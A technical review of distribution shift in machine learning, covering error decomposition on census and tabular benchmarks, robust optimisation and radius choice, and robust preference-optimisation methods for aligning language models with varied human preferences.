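When a model does worse in a new place, the developer first sees only the total drop in performance. Liu and colleagues used a method to find its causes that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky had developed for comparing two distributions on the inputs they share.

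Let p(x) and q(x) be the input densities of the source P and the target Q. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected error at x when labels follow the source, and R_Q(x) its expected error when they follow the target. The method defines a shared distribution S, whose density is high only where both p and q are high:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The rise in error then splits into three steps:

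$$\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_P]}_{\text{labels}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

In the middle step the inputs have the same distribution on both sides, so only a change in P(y | x) can cause a difference.

Suppose hospital A's triage model has the following error rates.

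| Patients | Share at A | Share at B | Share in S | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Older adults | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Children | 0% | 30% | 0% | no data | 40% |

The model's error is 14% at A and 27% at B. On the shared distribution, it is 15% with A's labels and 20% with B's. Of the 13-point rise, 1 point comes from moving to the shared distribution, 5 from the change in labels, and 7 from moving to B's full mix of patients, which includes children.

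Namkoong's 2024 slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, suggest a different remedy for each part. If the first part is large, the developer can reweight the training data. If the middle part is large, the remedy is new labels or different features, and if the last part is large, it is labelled examples of the new kinds of input.

To estimate the three steps, the developer trains a classifier to predict from x alone whether a record comes from the source or the target. If both samples are the same size, the classifier's probability π(x) for the target estimates q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Weighting source records by π(x) and target records by 1 − π(x) turns both samples into samples from S. Because the method needs labels from the target, the developer can use it to explain a drop but not to predict one.

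It also can't detect a change in the labels of inputs that occur in only one place, such as the children here, and it attributes any resulting errors to the change in inputs. The conditional share therefore applies only to the shared inputs and to the model whose errors it explains.

### How often the labels shift

The table shows seven pairs from the 2023 version. The drop is for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. R² measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy, across all 22 methods with 200 configurations each.

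| Label to predict | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Conditional share of the drop | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
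| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The first six shifts are natural. The researchers made the last one by resampling Californians so that the source was mostly young people and the target mostly older people, because they had found few natural shifts that came mainly from changes in the inputs.

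The pairs in the table were chosen to show a range of shifts, so the table doesn't show how common each kind is. The paper also analyzes 169 pairs to measure this, but its figures are inconsistent. The introduction says the shift is mainly conditional in 80% of them, while a later passage says conditional shift caused over half the drop in 87%. The paper also describes the 169 both as all the pairs in its settings and as the pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. If the second description is right, the result applies only to severe shifts. Either way, conditional shift is clearly common in these data.

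The R² column matters for choosing a model. The models that did best on the source also tended to do best on the target when the inputs caused most of the drop, but source accuracy was a much poorer guide when the labels caused most of it. The conditional share doesn't determine R² by itself, since the taxi data have the highest share in the table and a moderate R².

Earlier tests of robust methods on tabular data often used milder shifts. Liu and colleagues measured this by relative regret, the percentage by which a transferred model's error exceeds that of the best model for the target. They trained on the largest demographic group in each of five popular datasets, including COMPAS, and tested on the smallest. Relative regret was small on all five, which suggests that P(y | x) was similar across the groups. However, low relative regret is weaker evidence of similarity on noisy tasks, because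 even the best model has a high error. Three extra points of error are a relative regret of 10% if the best model is wrong 30% of the time, but 60% if it is wrong 5% of the time.

### A missing column in the census

Liu and colleagues suggest that conditional shift is common in tables because of missing variables. A census record, for example, leaves out much of what determines a person's income. A photograph usually contains nearly everything needed to label it, so its label rarely depends on where it was taken.

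If c is an unrecorded variable, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

so P(y | x) can change between places even if P(y | x, c) is the same everywhere. Suppose that, among people with a certain education and occupation, 70% of fluent English speakers earn over $50,000 and 20% of the others do. If 90% of these people are fluent in one place, 65% of them have a high income. If only 20% are fluent in another place, the figure is 30%, and the best prediction for the same record changes from yes to no. A model that also knows who is fluent can make the same predictions in both places.

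Something like this seems to have happened between California and Puerto Rico. To find the kinds of people whose labels had changed most, the researchers fitted one model to each place, using the shared weights, then fitted a shallow decision tree to predict where the two models disagreed. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs usually need good communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected the missing variable was English proficiency.

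The Census Bureau had collected a feature called ENG, but the standard version of the dataset omitted it. When Liu and colleagues added it, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. (The accuracies printed in their chart imply slightly smaller drops, of 9.6 and 1.8 points.) ENG improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 methods. In California, accuracy barely changed, from 81.4% to 81.5%, so a developer who tested features only on Californian data would probably have discarded ENG.

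The same feature brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota. A missing variable matters only if its distribution differs between the two places, so adding one column does not make a model robust in general. Namkoong attributes the conditional shift in the earlier West Virginia and Maryland example to another missing variable, education.

The δ bound of Duchi and colleagues allows for hidden variables in principle, but accounting for one with an effect this large would require a large δ, which would make the model very cautious.

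The researchers also tried adding 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, drawn either at random or only from the group that the tree had identified. The targeted records improved accuracy more than the random ones across five types of model. However, finding the group required labelled records from Puerto Rico, and the researchers already had 4,000. The comparison doesn't account for the work of collecting those records, or show that targeting would beat training on all the data already available. The researchers also warn that collecting data on particular groups can raise privacy concerns for marginalised people.

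### What the robust methods did

The robust methods in the 2023 version included CVaR and χ² training, each with and without outlier removal, and group robust training. They were competitive on three of the seven pairs: moving home, taxi rides and the resampled income data. On the other four they did worse than the leading methods, and their results varied greatly with their settings.

Tree ensembles such as XGBoost did well on six of the seven. Their accuracy fell about as much from source to target as that of other methods, so they may have done better on the target only because they fitted the source better.

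This comparison can't isolate the effect of the uncertainty set, because the robust methods used neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. Namkoong reports a later analysis of 10,000 robust models that varied the model class, the type of set, the radius and the validation method. The model class mattered most, and the effect of the set differed across prediction tasks. Robust training was unreliable even when the researchers scored models by their accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what robust training is designed to improve.

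One reason is that the adversary led the models to train for the wrong distribution. The researchers took the worst-case distribution from a robust model trained on California and used it to test ordinary logistic models, each trained on a different state. Even the model trained on California had low accuracy. An adversary that can reweight pairs (x, y) gives more weight to people whose incomes are unexpected given their records, and the resulting population may not resemble that of any real state.

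In another test, the researchers trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball. For predicting public insurance, this improved accuracy in the worst of the 50 target states but greatly reduced overall accuracy. A developer who cares only about the worst state might accept that, but one who is moving a model to a particular state probably would not.

These results do not rule out gains in other fields, because the 2023 datasets cover only economic and traffic data, and most of the comparisons are between US states. Liu and colleagues say that medical data, or features taken from neural networks, might show different kinds of shift.

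### A second benchmark with a steadier pattern

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers a wider range of fields, including healthcare, finance and education. It compares 19 types of model on 15 binary classification tasks. Source and target accuracy were linearly related, with a correlation of 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

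This result is compatible with WhyShift because the two studies compare different things. The change in label frequencies is the same for every model on a given task, so it can help explain differences only between tasks. In WhyShift, each R² describes differences between models on a single pair of places. A developer choosing a model for one known target needs this comparison between models.

On the sepsis task, almost every method had an accuracy of 98.8% on the source and 92.5% on the target. Such uniform scores suggest that the models predicted "no sepsis" for nearly everyone. If so, the drop in accuracy mostly reflects a rise in the share of patients with sepsis from about 1% to 7.5%, and we can't tell much from it about how well any method handles a shift.

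Robust methods had no clear advantage here either. On an unemployment task, CatBoost, another tree method, was 96.2% accurate on the target data, a robust network 96.1% and an ordinary network 96.0%. A group method that used the labels as its groups reached only 92.6% and was also less accurate on the source data.

### Language-model features and 32 labelled examples

Researchers can add a column only if someone has recorded the missing variable. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could compensate for missing variables. They wrote each census record as text, used a language model to convert the text into a list of 4,096 numbers (an embedding), and trained a small neural network on the embeddings.

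The study used three WhyShift prediction tasks and every ordered pair of 51 US states and territories, for 7,650 pairs in all. It compared 22 algorithms, including five kinds of robust training, in 261,000 configurations. For each task, the table includes only the pairs where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one point. It shows how often the embedding method was best.

| Task | No training on the target | After training on 32 target examples |
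|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved home | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The researchers used 32 labelled target examples to choose settings even for the models in the first column, so neither column shows results without target labels. They therefore also compared using 64 labels just to choose settings with using half of them for that and half for training. Splitting the labels worked better on the moving-home and public-insurance tasks.

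Training on target examples helped most where the conditional shift was strongest. For public insurance, it raised performance by 1.2 points on average over all pairs and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the strongest shifts.

An embedding of a person's record can't capture their English proficiency if the record doesn't mention it. The researchers therefore also gave the network an embedding of Wikipedia's description of each state's economy, which raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that suits uneven classes) for public insurance by another 1.4 points on average. A network trained on one state gets only one such description, so it can't learn from the source how differences between states affect the label and probably needs the target examples for that.

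In the study, only the neural networks used embeddings, while the trees and robust methods used the original columns. The results therefore show that embeddings and a few target labels can beat robust training on the original columns, but not whether robust training on the embeddings would have helped.

### Letting only some variables change

A developer who knows something about the coming shift can also build that knowledge into the uncertainty set. Namkoong describes experiments in which the adversary could change only a few chosen variables. From Nebraska to Louisiana, the relationship between income and public insurance changed most, so one version of the set allowed changes in income and the label. Results varied a lot with the variables chosen, so a wrong guess can hurt performance.

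Liu (2025), in *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts*, looks for the variables to which a trained model is most sensitive. Liu fixes an unacceptable loss, rather than a radius, and finds the smallest change to the data that produces it, then repeats the search for one feature at a time. A neural network that predicted income was most sensitive to the feature for American Indian race. Adversarial training that perturbed only this feature significantly raised accuracy for the worst-off racial group. The example concerns a flaw in the model, and the developer still has to judge whether the features to which the model is sensitive are also likely to shift in practice.

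*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a shift by a few named parameters. In its example, a model predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and any test result. A test order is itself evidence of disease. A new testing policy changes the strength of that evidence, so the covariate-shift assumption fails.

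Let O = 1 if a doctor orders the test, let A be age, and let Y = 1 if the patient is sick. The training probability of a test is σ(η(A, Y)), where σ is the logistic function and η is the log-odds. The shifted probability is

$$P_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y)=\sigma\big(\eta(A,Y)+\delta_1Y+\delta_0(1-Y)\big)$$

The two parameters change the odds of a test for sick and healthy patients, and everything else stays the same. If s is the amount added to the log-odds for a patient, that patient's weight under the new distribution is

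$$w_\delta=e^{sO}\,\frac{1+e^{\eta}}{1+e^{\eta+s}}$$

so the developer can estimate the loss under a new policy by reweighting existing records.

Suppose 10% of patients are sick, and doctors now test 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The table compares the training data with the worst case under two uncertainty sets, for a model that treats being tested as a sign of disease. The first set lets the odds of being tested change by at most a factor of two. The second is a subpopulation set with a minimum share of 20%, applied separately to the testing decisions for sick and healthy patients.

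| Distribution | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Chance of disease if tested | Chance of disease if not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 80% | 31% | 3% |
| Odds changed by a factor of two | 33% | 67% | 18% | 5% |
| 20% subpopulations | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row describes a hospital where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues find the same absurd result in their own example and use it to argue that a plausible subpopulation size is hard to choose. A model that ignored all information about tests would be unaffected by such policies, but it would also lose useful evidence when the testing policy can change only a little.

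The method evaluates a fixed model and does not train a new one. Finding the worst parameters is difficult because the loss can have many peaks and the weights can become extreme. For small shifts, the researchers therefore make the search efficient by approximating the loss with a quadratic function of δ. In a test with images, this approximation found more damaging shifts than direct reweighting and took far less time.

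The approach requires the developer to name what will change. To adapt it to the census example, a developer who suspected that the labels of college-educated office workers would change, but didn't know why, could let the log-odds of a high income vary for that group alone. This uncertainty set would allow conditional shift without letting the adversary pick out individuals by their incomes.

### Choosing settings with data from the target

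A small labelled sample from the target can also guide the choice of settings. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them for the move from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only Californian data and gave similar results, whether they picked the settings with the highest average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups or the highest accuracy on the worst subgroup. The fourth used validation data from Puerto Rico and substantially improved both the robust methods and the trees.

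The size of the sample limits how small a difference between models it can detect. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 7 percentage points on 32 examples, compared with 2.5 on 250. Comparing two models on the same examples removes some of this noise, but with 200 configurations, the one with the highest score may have come first by chance. A sample of this size is better suited to ruling out bad settings than to picking the best one.

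Often there is no such sample. A 2026 commentary, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, discusses a model that predicted which customers would leave a company. Covariate and conditional shift together made it much less accurate. The researchers could keep updating the model because they had access to new data from its use. The commentary notes that developers often lose such access or enter a market that has produced no data yet.

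### Setting the radius when the size or direction is known

Without target data, the developer has to choose the radius from what is known about the shift. Rules designed for sampling error don't help because they assume no shift, as *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) points out. Li, Mao and colleagues analysed the choice of radius for Wasserstein balls in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (August 2026).

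Let d be the Wasserstein distance between source and target, r the radius, and L the fastest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves. Their upper bound on the excess loss in the target contains two terms that depend on the radius:

$$L\,\max(d-r,\,0)\;+\;\Lambda_r$$

The first term is the part of the shift that lies outside the ball. The second, Λ_r, is the extra loss that an adversary with radius r could inflict on the best decision for the source, and it measures how much loss caution adds. The remaining terms do not depend on r.

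Suppose L = 1, d = 10 and Λ_r = 0.4r. Ordinary training (r = 0) gives a value of 10. The value falls to 7 at r = 5 and 4 at r = 10, then rises to 8 at r = 20, so the best radius is 10, the size of the shift.

But the bound does not always favour robust training. Λ_r can be as large as Lr, and then the sum is at least Ld, the value for ordinary training. This happens in the paper's introductory example, where robust training with any radius below 1 makes the same decision as ordinary training.

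Li and colleagues compare this method with robust satisficing, which has no radius. The developer instead sets an acceptable loss τ, and robust satisficing selects the decision whose expected loss rises above τ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data. If k is the rate of that rise, the shift adds kd to the bound instead of L max(d − r, 0).

If the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, a ball with r = d is the better choice under this analysis, since it is certain to contain the target. If the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, satisficing can do better. With L = 1, a true distance of 10 and a guess of 4, the ball leaves a distance of 6 uncovered, whereas satisficing with k = 0.5 has a shift term of only 5. If the guess is too high, the ball contains the target, but the penalty for caution grows with the guess.

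They tested this on a shop that stocks two products with an average demand of 50 each. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, and each leftover unit of either costs 1. When the developer knew only the size of the shift, robust training did better overall than satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training. The robust decision was to stock more of the second product, which helped when demand for that product rose but could hurt when demand rose mainly for the first.

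A larger radius also eventually made the decision worse when the developer knew that demand would rise mainly for the first product. The ball still contained shifts in every direction, and the adversary concentrated on the more expensive one. The comparison used the known direction only to calculate a radius. A set containing only shifts in that direction would use the information more fully and prepare the shop for the product whose demand was going to rise.

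The simulation had already restricted the uncertainty set in another way, by letting only the average demands change. For this problem, an unrestricted Wasserstein ball of the type studied gives the same decision as ordinary training, whatever its radius.

In a second simulation, ten stores ordered stock before an increase in demand and could later move goods between stores or place emergency orders. When the developer underestimated the increase, robust training and satisficing both generally cost less than ordinary training. When the developer overestimated it and initial stock was cheap, robust training ordered far too much and cost more than the other two methods. When initial stock was expensive, robust training ordered more cautiously and could cost less than satisficing. The right radius therefore depends on the size of the shift and the costs of overestimating and underestimating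 it.

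## Shifting human preferences in language model training

The census data from California and Puerto Rico lacked a column that affected the labels. In the preference data used to train language models, the missing column is often the identity of the person who gave the label. Two people shown the same prompt and the same two answers can prefer different ones, so a change to a population with different tastes is a conditional shift.

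### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on such comparisons. The input x is a prompt s with two answers, and the label y is which answer someone preferred. Write a⁺ for the preferred answer, a⁻ for the other, π_ref for the starting model's probabilities and π_θ for those of the model in training. The loss is

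$$\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function and σ(m) is the forecast probability that a person prefers a⁺. DPO is therefore a form of classification with log loss.

The constant β sets how much the model has to change the odds of its answers to change a forecast. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the correct margin m is log 4. With β = 0.1, the model reaches that margin by multiplying its odds of giving A instead of B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. After training, the model gives almost everyone A, including the 20% who prefer B.

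### Joint sets around the comparisons

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts an uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and preferences, using a KL ball in one version and a Wasserstein ball in the other. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) takes a similar approach with total variation and χ² sets, for the older method of fitting a reward model and then training the language model against it.

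Searching either ball exactly takes too much computation for a large model. For the KL ball, Xu and colleagues use the exponential weights described earlier, exp(ℓᵢ/τ), with a tuned temperature τ in place of the radius. At τ = 1, a comparison with a loss of 2 gets 4.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5. Some of their experiments use τ = 0.005. At that temperature, the formula as written gives a comparison 22,000 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower, so training would depend on little more than the highest-loss comparison in each batch.

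This adversary can only reweight preferences that someone expressed. If every annotator preferred the sympathetic answer, no weights will produce a population that prefers the practical one. A Wasserstein adversary could flip the label at some cost, but the tractable version replaces its moves with a penalty on the slope of the loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(\theta;z_i)+\rho_0\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\|^2}$$

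Here z is the whole example and ρ₀ is a tuned constant. The result that justifies this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, so the penalty is only a heuristic for a real change in preferences.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, for a model that is log-linear in fixed features, the robust parameters approach their large-sample values at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. Halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) points out a gap in the proof, which bounds the sampling error for one fixed set of parameters but then applies the bound to parameters chosen with the same data. Sahu and Wells supply the missing step and, under further conditions, prove the faster n^(−1/2) rate for robust DPO too. Both rates describe how quickly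 training approaches the robust solution as the data grows, not how well that solution suits people.

### Gains under simulated shifts

Xu and colleagues tested both robust versions with artificial judges. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that weighted an emotion classifier's anger score at 10% and its fear score at 90%. As the test preferences moved towards anger, plain DPO's score fell considerably, while the robust versions' scores stayed fairly stable.

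In another experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an equal mix of two scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 qualities. The robust versions beat DPO on all five test measures. In one run, the training labels came from two of these measures, helpfulness and correctness. Robust training therefore helped even on measures that had not shifted, probably by reducing overfitting. These models trained for four epochs, whereas in a separate experiment on the same base model, DPO did best after two.

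The largest gains were on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests instruction following, mathematics and reasoning. However, in *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) later trained the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model with plain DPO and got scores close to those of Xu and colleagues' robust model. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Xu and colleagues: DPO | Xu and colleagues: KL version | Jian and Yang: DPO | Jian and Yang: TPO |
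|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Hard mathematics | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |

The two teams prepared their data differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the 13-point gain on instruction following and the 19-point gain on mathematics came from a weak baseline. These tests also have right answers, so we can learn little from them about users with different tastes.

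### An 80/20 disagreement

Suppose the uncertainty set contains a population in which 80% prefer answer A and another in which 20% do. The table gives the expected log loss of several forecasts.

| Forecast that a person prefers A | Loss if 80% prefer A | Loss if 20% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 20%, depending on the population | 0.50 | 0.50 |

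A forecast of 50% has the smallest worst-case loss among forecasts that ignore the population, as is usual with a broad joint uncertainty set. In DPO, a 50% forecast means a margin of zero, so the model keeps its original odds between A and B. For example, a model that gave A nine times out of ten before training would still do so afterward.

Leaving the model unchanged can be sensible if the developer can't find out who is asking and both populations find the starting model's behaviour acceptable. It stops a majority in the training data from settling a contested question for everyone. It is a poor choice if the starting model behaves badly, because the model learns nothing from the comparison. It is also wasteful when the prompt, the conversation or a user's settings show which preference applies, since using that information reduces the loss to 0.50 for both populations.

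Hedging also doesn't produce a compromise. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who is stressed at work and asks for advice. Suppose 60% of people prefer sympathy (A) to a mixed answer (C), and C to a practical plan (B), while the other 40% have the opposite order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is their average chance of beating another answer. That favours A, which beats each alternative 60% of the time.

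If the set contains each of these two populations on its own, the robust forecast is 50% for every pair, and C has no advantage over A or B. Choosing C requires a measure of how satisfied each group would be. If A is worth 10 to one group and 0 to the other, while C is worth 7 to both, C has the best worst case. Chakraborty and colleagues use a similar method, which learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation and trains one policy that is robust across them.

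### Naming the group in the prompt

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds the group to the prompt so that the model can condition on whose preferences apply. The adversary may change the weights of the groups, but not the prompts or preferences within each group. The uncertainty set therefore allows P(y | x) to change but not P(y | x, g), where g is the group. Because g is part of the input, changing the group weights is only covariate shift, and one model can suit every group.

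They tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, they marked the country's most popular option as preferred to a random other option. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, with a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. Compared with training on the same loss averaged over all the data, robust training gave lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries.

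These are real differences between populations, but the labels leave out disagreement within each country. If 40% choose one option and 35% another, the training data mark the first as better. Ramesh and colleagues tested on the same five countries they trained on, so the results don't show how well the model would work in other countries.

Their method gave extra weight to two groups that the base model already handled badly. If they numbered the countries in the order listed, the two were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data, so a shortage of examples did not cause the base model's poor performance. They acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when the groups are equal in size and difficulty. This fits the earlier results on covariate shift.

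### Separate limits for groups, prompts and preferences

TPO, Jian and Yang's method, gives each source of shift its own radius. The adversary can change the group shares by a limited amount, move the numerical representation of a prompt a short distance, and flip up to a share ρ of the preference labels for any prompt and pair of answers. The choice of candidate answers for each prompt stays fixed. Because the limits are separate, a developer who expects new prompts but stable preferences can set ρ to zero, which a single joint ball doesn't allow.

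The effect of the label flips has a simple formula. Since a flip raises the logistic loss by exactly m, the worst case is

$$\max_{0\le q\le\rho}\big[(1-q)\,\ell(m)+q\,\ell(-m)\big]=\ell(m)+\rho\,\max(m,0)$$

For ρ below one half, this is smallest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which corresponds to a predicted probability of 1 − ρ. For larger ρ, the best margin is zero.

The formula treats the recorded preference as certain. If different annotators compared the same answers and 80% preferred A, the same calculation gives a best forecast of 0.8(1 − ρ) or 50%, whichever is larger. The last column below shows the factor by which training then multiplies the odds of A over B when β = 0.1.

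| ρ | Forecast if all annotators prefer A | Forecast if 80% prefer A | Change in the odds of A, if 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | × 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 76% | × 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 64% | × 300 |
| 0.375 | 62.5% | 50% | × 1 |

A moderate radius makes the forecast less confident but has little effect on which answer most people get. Only a radius close to the one that removes the preference would give the minority much chance of seeing B.

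Jian and Yang built four shifts from the emotion data. The first changes the shares of six clusters, the second replaces words in the prompts with synonyms, the third changes the mix of two reward functions, and the fourth combines all three. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The last four columns show accuracy on the worst cluster.

| Training | Average, no shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
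|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Joint Wasserstein set | 84.9% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| TPO, preferences only | 85.6% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| TPO, all three | 87.0% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

The full method beat DPO by about four to six points on each single shift without lowering average accuracy. But matching the uncertainty set to the shift mattered less than the design suggests. Guarding only against changes in prompts worked better under a preference shift than guarding against changes in preferences, and better under a group shift than guarding against changes in groups. Guarding against prompt changes probably works as a general regulariser.

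The joint Wasserstein set was less reliable. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its average accuracy was lower than plain DPO's in all five tests, including by 1.6 points under the preference shift. Jian and Yang report that full TPO still had the highest average accuracy there.

They also flipped some of the training labels and tested on clean ones. With random flips, a method designed to correct for random label noise did best. When an attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest margins, TPO did best at high flipping rates, as expected from its penalty on large margins. This result shows a defence against corrupted data, but it isn't evidence about people with different tastes.

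### Sources of answers and uncertain rewards

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address a different change. Training data often mix answers that people wrote or chose with answers from other language models. Their method, DoRA, lets the mix of answer sources change and tries to keep training focused on a target distribution of answers that people prefer. A classifier estimates how closely each example's answers resemble the target, which gives a factor hᵢ, and training minimises

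$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\exp\big(h_i\,\ell_i/\lambda\big)\Big)$$

Suppose an unusual example has a loss of 3 and a factor of 0.2, and another example has a loss of 1 and a factor of 1. With λ = 1, an ordinary KL adversary gives the first example 7.4 times the weight of the second. Under DoRA, the second has about 7.5 times the influence of the first on training.

DoRA's gains over DPO were small. When GPT-4o compared the models' replies in a dialogue task with the dataset's preferred answers, DoRA raised the win rate from 74.8% to 75.4% on Mistral-7B and from 72.9% to 75.4% on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with error margins of one to two points. With four answers per prompt, DoRA gained between 1.5 and 4.5 points over DPO on dialogue and summarisation, but on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the score fell from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that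 the preferred answers in that training set came from several sources, which made the target hard to identify.

DoRA helped another training loss, LIRE, much more. On Mistral-7B, it raised LIRE's dialogue win rate from 72.8% to 84.0%. The KL adversary alone lowered the win rate to 65.0%, while the classifier's factors alone raised it to 80.8%, so most of the gain came from the classifier's information about the target. The classifier learns that target from the answers the annotators chose. DoRA therefore reinforces the tastes already in the data and does not protect against a shift to a population with different tastes.

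Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, assume a fixed population but treat the estimated rewards as uncertain. Each answer's true reward may differ from its estimate r by up to κ, which is larger for answers that annotators have rarely compared with others. The worst case is r − κ, so the robust model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−κ/β) and rescales. This protects against sampling error but not against a change in what users want.

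In a simulated grid with risky and safe actions, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut violations of the safety constraint by 73%. The test doubled the randomness of the environment but did not change preferences. On a language model, accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 67%, too wide to detect a modest gain.

### Tests on observed differences

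Constructed shifts make it easy to vary the size of the change, but the experimenter decides what changes. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, instead used differences that already exist between preference datasets. They trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others. A smaller model provided the training labels, and one question was whether the larger reward models would outperform it.

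Le and colleagues found that success on the original dataset often failed to carry over to others. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal representations improved transfer overall. A Qwen model trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 0.3 points on that dataset and by 4.7 on UltraFeedback, but was 2.6 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Le and colleagues did not test robust DPO. Sahu and Wells tested their own robust methods on Anthropic's data after training elsewhere, and report better results than both robust and ordinary baselines. In such comparisons, the prompts, answers and annotation rules change along with the people, so nobody can tell whether a gain comes from handling new preferences.

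A cleaner test would train on some populations and hold out another that judged the same prompts and answers. The survey data that Ramesh and colleagues used would allow this, at least for multiple-choice questions. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes PRISM, a dataset of ratings of model answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with their backgrounds and stated values. Its participants wrote their own prompts, so a comparison between countries would mix differences in topic with differences in taste. None of the robust DPO studies discussed here held out a real population in this way.

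Such a test would also have to separate differences between people from inconsistency within one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. An adversary that selects comparisons by their loss can't distinguish this noise from a minority view.

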